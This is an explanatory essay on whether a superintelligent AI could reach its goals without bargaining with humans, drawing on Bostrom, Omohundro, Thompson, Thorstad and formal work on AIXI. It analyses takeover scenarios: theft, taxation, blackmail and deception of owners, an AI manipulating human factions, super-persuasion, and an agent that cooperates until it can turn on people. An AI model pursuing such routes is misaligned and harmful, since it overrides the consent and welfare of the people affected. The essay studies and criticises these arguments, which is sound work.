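# Could a superintelligence reach its goals without negotiating with humans, and what does "most capable possible agent" mean?

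## The question and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether one would ever have to bargain with people to reach its goals. Some expect that it would always find another way. Others reply that even a very powerful agent may gain more by trading than by taking what it wants, or may need people for things it cannot get by thinking alone. Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. One writer means an AI that beats every human expert, while another means the "most capable possible agent", which no other possible agent could outperform.

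The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Having a goal here means only that the AI consistently chooses in favour of some outcome; it need not feel anything about paperclips. The AI needs zinc, which people own. It can buy zinc at the market price, in exchange for money, effort or computing power, or pay in advance for zinc that nobody has produced yet. It can steal the whole stock, or it can take a share every year and leave the owners just enough to keep them producing, which Thompson calls taxation and also "a kind of theft". He also mentions fraud and blackmail. If the AI has the machinery, it can mine a deposit that nobody owns.

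### Negotiation and bypass

Buying the zinc is negotiation because the AI reaches its goal through an agreement that the owners are free to refuse. The other routes are forms of bypass, which means reaching a goal without anyone's free agreement, by force, by deception, by manipulation or by not involving people at all.

| Route to the zinc | Does the AI need people to do anything? | Can they freely refuse? | Kind of route |
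|---|---|---|---|
| Buy it, on delivery or in advance | Yes, produce it and hand it over | Yes | Negotiation |
| Tax it | Yes, keep producing | No | Bypass |
| Threaten the owners | Yes, hand it over | No | Bypass |
| Deceive or manipulate the owners | Yes, hand it over | No, since they do not know what they are agreeing to or why | Bypass |
| Steal it | No, once it exists | No | Bypass |
| Mine an unowned deposit | No | The question does not arise | Bypass |

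Evidence that an AI needs humans does not show that it must negotiate with them. An AI that collects zinc as a tax needs miners just as much as one that buys it. An AI that could manage without people might also buy from them because buying was cheaper, so trade does not show that it needs them.

Threats can be hard to tell from offers because both can end in a signed contract. Each side's outside option, which is what it gets if no agreement is reached, helps to distinguish them. Neither side accepts less than that. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the zinc is worth 100 to its owners and that the AI could mine the same amount elsewhere for 130. Any price between 100 and 130 then leaves both sides better off. If the AI could steal the zinc at a total cost of 20, counting the risk of resistance, it would not pay any price the owners would accept. If theft also carried a guaranteed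 fine of 150, both sides would again gain from a deal. Thompson's first model has this structure. His AI prefers unpunished theft to trade and trade to punished theft, so it buys when the humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it.

A threat makes refusing worse for the other party. If the AI can credibly threaten to flood the mine, the owners may sign an agreement to give up the zinc for nothing. They were free to refuse only if refusing would have left them as well off as if the AI had never approached them. The AI's motives do not matter for this test, so an AI that buys zinc only because a government would punish it for stealing is still negotiating with the owners.

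An agent can recruit very large numbers of people by deceiving them. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as cases where a few hundred men defeated millions. Another replied that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers, mistakenly assuming they would keep their favoured position afterwards. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later added that an AI would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or manipulating events behind the scenes. Such an AI would depend on armies of people, none of whom had agreed to what it was actually doing.

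### Why very different goals make resources useful

The reasoning in the zinc case applies to many goals besides making paperclips. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run on, and money for chess books and tutors would help. It therefore has a reason to acquire both, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general version, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things, including resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to use many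 resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep using more resources to verify the count, as long as checking doesn't require it to give up anything it cares about. Bostrom adds that agents without readily available technology may not gain enough from expansion to justify the resources it takes, and that the presence of rivals of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

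This gives the AI a reason to want zinc, but not a reason to steal it rather than buy it. Omohundro himself puts trade first in his list of the ways such systems would take what others have: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases his criticism on a further distinction between finding something useful and pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that power is useful to many agents is therefore weaker than the claim that many agents will pursue it. Even the claim that they will pursue some power is weaker than what the argument for catastrophe needs, since most people do that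 and very few try to rule the world. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also reaches a milder result than Bostrom's conclusion might suggest. Using decision theory, he finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance, but this bias is much weaker than a fixed policy of seizing power.

The bank example is reassuring only if the AI has something like Thorstad's scruples, and Omohundro's chess robot has none. An agent is misaligned if its goals differ from those of the people affected and give their welfare too little weight or none. This covers a wide range of agents. Thompson assumes an AI that gives human welfare zero weight. Thorstad points out that a system which slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned on common definitions, and nobody should expect it to overthrow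 governments to promote tea. He thinks the step from slight to drastic misalignment needs its own argument. As evidence against assuming that step, he reports telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asking whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. The refusal counts against the picture of a machine that follows instructions with no grasp of what people mean by them, but it is weak evidence about how a far more capable agent would act when it had real power and something to gain.

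### How large a lead the AI would need

An AI could embezzle a truckload of zinc by outwitting one company, but taking all the zinc against the will of everyone who owns or uses it would require much more, usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. Both definitions describe a lead in power large enough to prevail over all opposition combined.

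Whether an AI has a lead depends on everyone else's capabilities as well as its own, so no fixed level of intelligence guarantees one. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a present-day state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear powers' ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Rivals may also have AI of their own. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that such a lead is possible, despite the objection that the rest of the world would be going through its own intelligence explosion and one actor would have to out-innovate all the others combined.

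In the discussion that Grace opened, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave rough figures for a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 10,000-fold, he wrote, it would still have only a modest fraction of world output, and after a 1,000-fold rise it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this set the bar too high, because a project that controlled the right small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, would not need half of the whole. Christiano granted that an abrupt change in what matters could have the same effect. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if everything else suddenly lost its value, though he thought this unlikely.

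A superintelligence may rely more on manipulation than on force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a national AI project could gain a decisive advantage through disinformation, propaganda and "super-persuasion" instead of physical or cyber attack. People would then be cooperating because they had been manipulated, so the project would still have bypassed negotiation.

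### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for an AI that never has to negotiate can be set out as follows.

1. The agent is maximally capable: no other possible agent would outperform it.
2. Such an agent finds the best available route to its goal.
3. At least one available route avoids human consent.
4. That route serves the goal better than every agreement that people would freely accept.
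5. Nothing in the agent's values or its way of reasoning holds it back from taking that route.

Therefore the agent does not negotiate.

In premises 2 and 3, a route is "available" only if the agent can actually take it, given its resources, its position and the laws of nature. Premises 1 and 2 are about how good the agent is at choosing, whereas premise 3 is about the situation it chooses in. Premise 4 requires the AI's best bypass to be better for it than the cheapest deal that the owners would prefer to keeping their zinc. This premise can be false even for an AI that would win any fight, if it would lose more in the fight than the zinc is worth.

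Many statements of the argument do not separate these steps. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the 2014 book, includes the premise that even an early-stage superintelligence is clever enough and well enough equipped to take control of everything on the planet, including people. This covers premise 3 but leaves premise 4 unstated, because being able to take something does not make taking it the best plan.

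Each premise has its critics.

- Against premise 1, Thorstad cites Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, along with earlier work of his own, for doubts that engineers will be able to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070, let alone a maximal agent.
- On premise 2, he cites the philosopher Adam Bales in support of the point that AI systems may not be well described as having goals and optimizing for them.
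- Christiano's remarks bear on premise 3, at least for theft on a large scale: the thief has to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and he finds it likelier that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would rob the world without serious repercussions.
- Thompson denies premise 4 for cases in which people can punish theft or can withhold what they have not yet produced, because the AI then does better by paying.
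- Thorstad's main target is premise 5.

Thompson's paper also contains models in which the AI taxes people because taxation yields more than plunder. Those models matter a great deal for human welfare, but they don't refute the conclusion of the numbered argument, because an AI that taxes people still isn't negotiating with them.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give an early statement of the view in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They expect that an AI as skilled as its makers at designing AI could improve itself in rapid cycles, and that cheap computing power might let copies of it soon outnumber people. Such a system might surpass humanity in harvesting resources, manufacturing, scientific discovery, social aptitude and strategic action. People might then be unable to negotiate with it, "just as chimpanzees are not in a position to negotiate with humans".

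Chimpanzees are in that position for two reasons, and only one of them carries over easily. They cannot understand a contract or make a promise about next year, whereas people can do both, and a superintelligence could presumably explain its terms to them. Chimpanzees also have almost no leverage: what humans want from them, humans can usually take. Whether people would have as little leverage over a superintelligence is just what premises 3 and 4 assert, and the comparison illustrates those premises without giving independent support for them. (Other writers use ants for the same purpose, and ask whether humans would trade with ants if ants could talk.)

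Muehlhauser and Bostrom offer a separate reason for expecting conflict. A machine with almost any final goal, even solving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), would want the resources people depend on. It would recognize that people do not want to give them up, and would therefore see people as a threat to its goal, "to be mitigated however possible". In the zinc case, paying the owners is one way to mitigate that threat. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give no reason to think it is the worst way, so premise 4 still needs a defence.

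### Not negotiating and killing everyone

Bostrom's book and much of the later literature are about existential catastrophe. The numbered argument has a narrower conclusion, that the agent does not negotiate, and people could survive that. An AI that mined an unowned deposit far from any town might never affect them. An AI that taxed zinc would want the miners alive and working. A benevolent AI might also act without asking, as a doctor does with an unconscious patient.

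An AI might also negotiate and still kill everyone, for example by buying all its zinc honestly but poisoning the air with its factories. Or it might be able to cause mass destruction but not to force people to give it what it wants. The EA Forum entry makes this point when it treats world domination as potentially much harder than threatening destruction. A state with a few nuclear weapons can kill millions of people but still has to bargain for zinc. And an AI that negotiates now may stop later. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It cooperates with people until it expects to calculate more digits in a world without them, and then turns on them.

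## Superintelligence defined by comparison with humans

Most definitions of superintelligence require an AI to outperform humans, but they differ over which humans, and some leave this unspecified. The choice matters for bargaining because an AI that is cleverer than any one person may still be weaker than millions of people with factories, courts and armies.

### Which humans?

The lowest standard for superintelligence is surpassing the best single human. The person with the greatest ability across all fields would still be a beginner at most things, since nobody has time to master surgery, contract law and chip design. An AI that only matched an ordinary specialist in every field would beat that person overall without beating any leading specialist. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that such a system would arguably be a form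 of superintelligence, but they reserve the term for something stronger.

A harder standard compares the AI with the best human in each field. The AI must argue better than the best barrister and design better chips than the best engineer, but it has to outperform only one person at a time.

The hardest standard is a comparison with all of humanity, including its institutions and machines. Companies and states can build an airliner, which nobody can do alone, because they divide the work, keep records and replace the people who leave.

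Only this last standard bears directly on whether people could resist an AI or whether it would have to bargain with them. If an AI started stealing zinc, the zinc's owners would call the police, their insurers and their government, which might call other governments, and all of them would use computers. An AI that could beat any one of these people might not be able to beat them all together. But people seldom all act together. The Spanish conquerors won with the help of local rebels, and an AI might likewise prevail because people were divided, even if it could not outperform all of them together.

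### Definitions in order of strength

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), describing an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this requires the machine to far surpass the best human in each field, but not a group of people working together. That leaves a gap in Good's best-known inference, that such a machine could design better machines than people can and so set off an "intelligence explosion". If thousands of engineers design the machines together, a system that surpassed each engineer individually might still make slower progress than the whole group. Many copies of the system could close the gap, but the definition doesn't include copies.

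Later writers kept the field-by-field comparison but dropped the word "all". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. METR, which evaluates AI systems, writes in *AGI* of a superintelligence "more capable of intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans". Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a somewhat lower standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and writing.

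Bostrom's definition from 2014 is harder to place. A mind counts as superintelligent if, in "virtually all domains of interest", it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". "Humans" could mean each human separately or all of them together. A runner can be faster than every other runner in a race and still lose to a relay team. Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take, and they compare differently with humanity as a whole:

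- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would fit 114 years of thinking into an hour. A shipment of zinc that took three weeks to arrive would still take three weeks.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system, in many very general domains. Since companies and research communities are existing systems of this kind, this form has to beat groups as well as individuals.
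- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It might have ideas that no number of people would reach however long they worked, which makes it the hardest of the three to compare with any quantity of human labour.

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky and others last updated in 2016, defines a superintelligence as "either 'strongly superhuman', or else at least 'optimal', across all cognitive domains". Strongly superhuman means better than all humans by a significant margin, and optimal means that doing better is impossible. The entry adds that the AI's estimates should be at least as good as those of "every human and human group", and that it should be an efficient agent, meaning that no plan people could suggest would serve its goals better than the one it follows. Having better judgement than a group does not imply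 that the AI could produce as much as the group.

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks". Better tools make people more capable, and people could even match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. The definition therefore fixes the human side of the comparison as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI must reliably outperform them and finish at least about ten times sooner. Even with only 10,000 experts, that means outperforming 100,000 years of skilled work in about one year. Such a group is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, which is still far smaller than humanity.

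They also considered a test based on human obsolescence, which an AI would pass if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They decided against it, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had no more thinking to contribute, they might still be needed to direct the AI towards results they find worthwhile. An AI with other goals would not need that direction, but it might need things that people own.

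Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* goes further by requiring that a superintelligence outperform "collective human expertise". It predicts that dealing with such a system would be "more like negotiating with a different (and more advanced) civilization" than like talking to another mind. The definition does not settle whether such a civilization would negotiate or invade.

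The most demanding comparison is with everything humanity could achieve by coordinating worldwide, without help from other advanced AI. It belongs to an account of superintelligence that starts with how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Engineers can train a system separately for each task, as they did for Go and StarCraft. A system can also apply what it learns from some tasks to very different ones, as people do when they run companies with brains that evolved for another way of life. An AI that ran companies well would probably have to do the same, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and nobody can simulate a company's whole environment. How an AI learns affects whether it could reach its goals without negotiating with humans, because a struggle against the world's governments would also be new, with no large set of past examples to train on. An AI that had beaten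 people at many familiar tasks through separate training for each might do badly in such a struggle, whereas one that generalised well would be better prepared.

Even this comparison leaves out any AI that people would have to use in a real conflict. Genewein and colleagues limit people to the tools of 2010, and the worldwide comparison excludes advanced AI. Both restrictions make sense in a definition, because otherwise people could always catch up by using a superintelligence of their own.

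### Campaigns, a bill and an executive order

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The accompanying text defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Like Bostrom's "humans", "all humans" could mean every individual or everyone together. An Asia Times article by one of the signatories also uses the phrase without clarifying it. The difference matters a great deal for an argument about resistance, but it may matter little for a campaign, since a ban on systems that outperform every individual would also cover systems that outperform everyone together.

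In September 2026, the American legislators Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many different areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify which humans. If the standard is an ordinary person, this clause covers AI much weaker than any of the definitions above require, perhaps including some existing systems. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports a stricter wording, which requires the AI to exceed human performance across most domains.

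The bill's other definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down or weakening the US government, regardless of how their thinking compares with a human's. That ability is close to a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that has it can by definition get around human consent, so premise 3 of the argument for an AI that never negotiates is true of it, at least where the goal is power over people. The definition gives no reason to expect that an AI brilliant at cognitive tasks will also meet it. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

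The White House uses the term differently. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), commits the companies to internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside evaluation and supervision by a board committee. These commitments concern companies that train and deploy "frontier models", meaning the most advanced current models, and do not depend on whether a model is better than humans at anything. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not define "super intelligence".

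An executive order of the same day tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the old term's legal meaning. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that meaning covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films can meet this description. The order also gave a presidential adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new federal definition, but it does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can change the statute. Until the legal definition changes, an American official's use of "super intelligence" for a system is no evidence that the system is better than people at anything.

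### Tic-tac-toe, a stubborn person and a million chips

Three cases show how much these definitions guarantee. The simplest is tic-tac-toe, in which two players who make no mistakes always draw. Taken literally, Good's definition implies that no machine could ever be ultraintelligent, because no machine can far surpass a person who already plays perfectly. Bostrom's "virtually all", the *Statement*'s "essentially all" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "almost every" avoid this problem by allowing exceptions, but leave unclear which other tasks might be exceptions. Arbital's wording covers the case directly, because it accepts optimal performance, and perfect play is optimal. Comparing the machine with all of humanity makes no difference, because eight billion people cannot play tic-tac-toe better than one careful person. Even a simple tic-tac-toe program might meet the executive order's definition,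 because it makes decisions that influence a virtual environment.

Arbital adds that a superintelligence might sabotage its opponent in a real game that it strongly wanted to win. It may have far more options outside the game than on the board, depending on what it can affect. If it can send only the number of a square, it cannot interfere with the player.

The next case is a mine owner who has sworn never to sell, and whom the AI can reach only by text. A superintelligence by any of the field-by-field definitions would be more persuasive than the best human salesman or diplomat, unless persuasion were one of the permitted exceptions, but it could still fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best human persuaders win over one such owner in a hundred. An AI that won over ten would be far better than they are and would still fail with ninety. Some owners may be impossible to persuade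 with any message, just as a perfect tic-tac-toe player is impossible to beat. An AI that failed with one of them could still meet Arbital's definition, because nobody could have done better. Comparing the AI with thousands of experts, or with everyone alive, only raises the standard to whatever they could achieve with the same owner.

METR cites research in which text written by language models was more persuasive than text written by people, but adds that the effect of such text on public opinion so far is unclear, and that distributing content may be harder than producing it. Persuading more readers overall shows little about whether an AI could persuade the most stubborn one, who can also stop reading. If she refuses to sell her zinc, that does not show that the AI needs an agreement with her, since it might buy from someone else or take the zinc.

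The last case is obtaining a million advanced chips. This partly requires thinking, such as designing the chips, planning the factory and finding a supplier, and most of the definitions imply that a superintelligence would be excellent at these tasks. But someone must also manufacture the chips or already own them. Amodei wrote in January 2025, as quoted on Glenn Lockwood's page of collected predictions, that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A superintelligence might therefore run on a million chips from the start, but they would belong to the company that built it. It could ask the company for more, order new ones, or break into other people's data centres. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes ordering materials over the internet, though a supplier can refuse an order.

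Comparing an AI with all of humanity is also ambiguous, as the chip example shows. Humanity can produce a million chips because it owns the factories. If the AI has to match everything humanity can do, it needs factories or access to them, so the definition assumes the AI has resources when how it would get them is in dispute. If it only has to think better than humanity, it could draw up a better production plan than anyone else but lack the factories to carry it out.

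### Resources, position and time

Suppose two copies of one superintelligent system are running. Engineers keep the first on a sealed test machine and will switch it off in an hour. The second manages a company's data centres and has a budget, an internet connection and several years. The comparisons of thinking ability put both copies in the same class. The first may have nothing to use except offers of help, so it might have to bargain for almost anything it wants. The second may be able to get what it wants by buying, deceiving or stealing. Similarly, a chess grandmaster whose skill is unchanged can lose to a decent amateur when starting without a queen and both rooks.

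Amodei lists the AI's means of communication, Genewein and colleagues specify how fast it must work, and the bill's clause about disempowering humanity assumes that the AI has whatever it needs to succeed. But none of the definitions that compare an AI's abilities with those of humans states what the AI owns, who controls its hardware and how long it has to act, so none is enough by itself to determine whether the AI would need an agreement with humans.

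These definitions don't show that a superintelligence would need an agreement with humans, either. Genewein and colleagues stress that even an AI far beyond human intelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Arbital agrees but warns against taking comfort from this, just as a flame-retardant suit is no protection against a supernova even though a supernova is not infinitely hot. An AI with limits could still have several ways to reach its goals without human consent, and the table shows how far each definition goes towards establishing that.

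| Definition | Human yardstick | What follows about negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2026 | None | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar, clause on performance | Human performance; which humans is left open | Nothing |
| Good; Yudkowsky and Soares | The best human in each field | The AI could outthink any one opponent; organised resistance is left open |
| Bostrom; *Statement on Superintelligence* | Humans, either one at a time or all together | Depends on the reading |
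| Arbital | Every human, and every group in matters of judgement | People could not suggest a better plan; the best plan might still be a deal |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with the tools of 2010 | The AI could outdo a research field or a corporation; states and armies are left open |
| Comparison with worldwide coordination | All of humanity, without advanced AI | The AI could outthink a united humanity; who controls the mines and factories is left open |
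| Sanders and Casar, clause on disempowerment | None; the test is power over humanity | The AI could seize power without consent; a deal might still serve it better |

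## Superintelligence defined as the best possible agent

Some researchers define superintelligence without comparing it to humans and ask what the best possible agent would be. Premise 1 of the argument for an AI that never negotiates assumes such an agent, but an agent can be the best only by a stated measure and under stated limits. An agent can be the best at chess and bad at buying zinc, and the best agent that runs on one laptop will achieve less than the best one that runs on a million chips.

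### A score for every agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn that definition into a formula.

They first describe everything an agent does as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number measuring how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many heads will come up each time. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices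 and changes the guess. In the zinc case, an action could be an offer to a mine owner or an order to a digging robot, and the reward could rise with the number of paperclips.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that gives its next action after any possible history of signals.
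- μ (mu) is one environment, including its rule for handing out rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment hands out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
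- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments, which are those whose probabilities a computer could work out if it had enough time.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also fits these four numbers but continues with 58, an answer that is marked wrong on an intelligence test.

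An agent scores higher by doing well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores very low because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

An agent with a high score can still fail on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one, handing over the note if the player says yes. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots whoever says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, so even a maximal agent could make that choice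 and fail.

Legg and Hutter also deliberately left out of the formula the resources an agent needs to run. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They also don't mind if an agent looks up its answers in an impossibly large table, as long as it does well. This may be reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it leaves out the chips and electricity that a real agent would have to get from someone.

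### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent that gets the highest score, which he calls AIXI. He begins with an easier case, in which the agent already knows how its environment works. It can then go through all possible policies and adopt the one with the highest expected reward, and Hutter remarks that this is easy only because the assumption is so unrealistic. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computable one:

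1. It gives each environment a starting weight according to its simplicity, as in the formula above. These starting weights are its prior.
2. After each observation and reward, it shifts weight towards the environments that made those signals likely and away from the rest.
3. For each action open to it, it works through every possible continuation: what each environment might send back, what AIXI would do next, and so on to the end of its planning period.
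4. It averages the total reward over all these continuations, using the current weights.
5. It takes the action with the highest average, and returns to step 2.

An AIXI agent rewarded for zinc would consider worlds where the police catch thieves and worlds where they don't. Without being told to, it will investigate which kind it is in whenever the information is likely to bring in more reward than it loses by investigating, and it will stop when it is sure enough.

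Hutter gives arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Genewein and colleagues explain that this means no other agent has a higher average reward over all computable environments, given the starting weights. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment, as the dim player did. AIXI's top rank is also less informative than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

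### Why nobody can build it

No computer can run AIXI. To find the complexity of an environment, a computer would need to find the shortest program that describes it. That would require determining whether each shorter program eventually produces the right output or runs forever, and no general method can do this. Even if the complexities were known, step 3 would be infeasible. If an agent has ten possible actions and the environment has ten possible replies, the next fifty rounds can go 10^100 different ways.

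Some programs that approximate AIXI are certain to improve with more computing power, though Genewein and colleagues note that the crudest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. The score is just as hard to calculate. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach its true value, so turning the score into a practical test is not straightforward.

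Without a limit on program size, there is also no most intelligent program for premise 1 to refer to. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. Such an agent could store AIXI's choices for its first thousand or million rounds and do anything afterwards, when too little reward remains to matter. But no computable agent reaches AIXI's score exactly, so for every program there is another with a higher score.

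### Why the maximum depends on choices

Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, people sell zinc and guard it well, and in the second, the zinc is unguarded. Agent 1 is good at trading but bad at stealing, and agent 2 is the reverse.

| | Guarded zinc | Unguarded zinc | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
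| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The trader is the more intelligent agent in one of the last two columns and the thief is in the other, although neither agent has changed. In universal intelligence, each environment's weight depends on its complexity, which in turn depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. For pure prediction, the choice matters little because changing the machine alters the number of mistakes only by a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter show that no such limit holds for agents that act.

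Leike and Hutter's main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy that a computer can follow, they construct a reference machine that makes AIXI think it very likely that the first departure from the policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as AIXI obeys, it observes exactly what it would if there were no such punishment, so none of its experience counts against the belief. It could learn the truth only by disobeying, and it will not risk that unless it expects almost no reward from obeying. With such a prior, AIXI might correctly predict only every third item in a string of zeros and ones, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

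Whether an agent with the highest possible universal intelligence would trade depends on the reference machine used to define the measure. For example, a computer can follow the policy "always buy zinc at the asking price." On a suitable reference machine, AIXI would therefore keep buying as long as it expected more than, say, 1% of the greatest possible reward from doing so, even if it could steal the zinc and never be caught. On another machine, it would always steal. Each of these agents is maximally intelligent by the measure built on its own machine.

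One can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while many simpler agents score at least 0.99. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine makes its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

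Hutter had earlier proved, without relying on the weights, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every agent, so the proof gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Whenever a rival acts differently from a given agent, there is an environment where the given agent's choice earns more reward than the rival's.

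These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their proofs don't show that AIXI would behave foolishly with an ordinary one. Critics of the proofs would need a principled way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones, and nobody has found one. One proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

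They trace the trouble to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards cannot spend long checking its initial beliefs, so the bias in them can last forever. Other researchers have designed an agent that explores more and eventually does well whichever machine is used, but it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. "Doing well" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current situation, so it can meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference.

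Two other choices affect who comes out on top.

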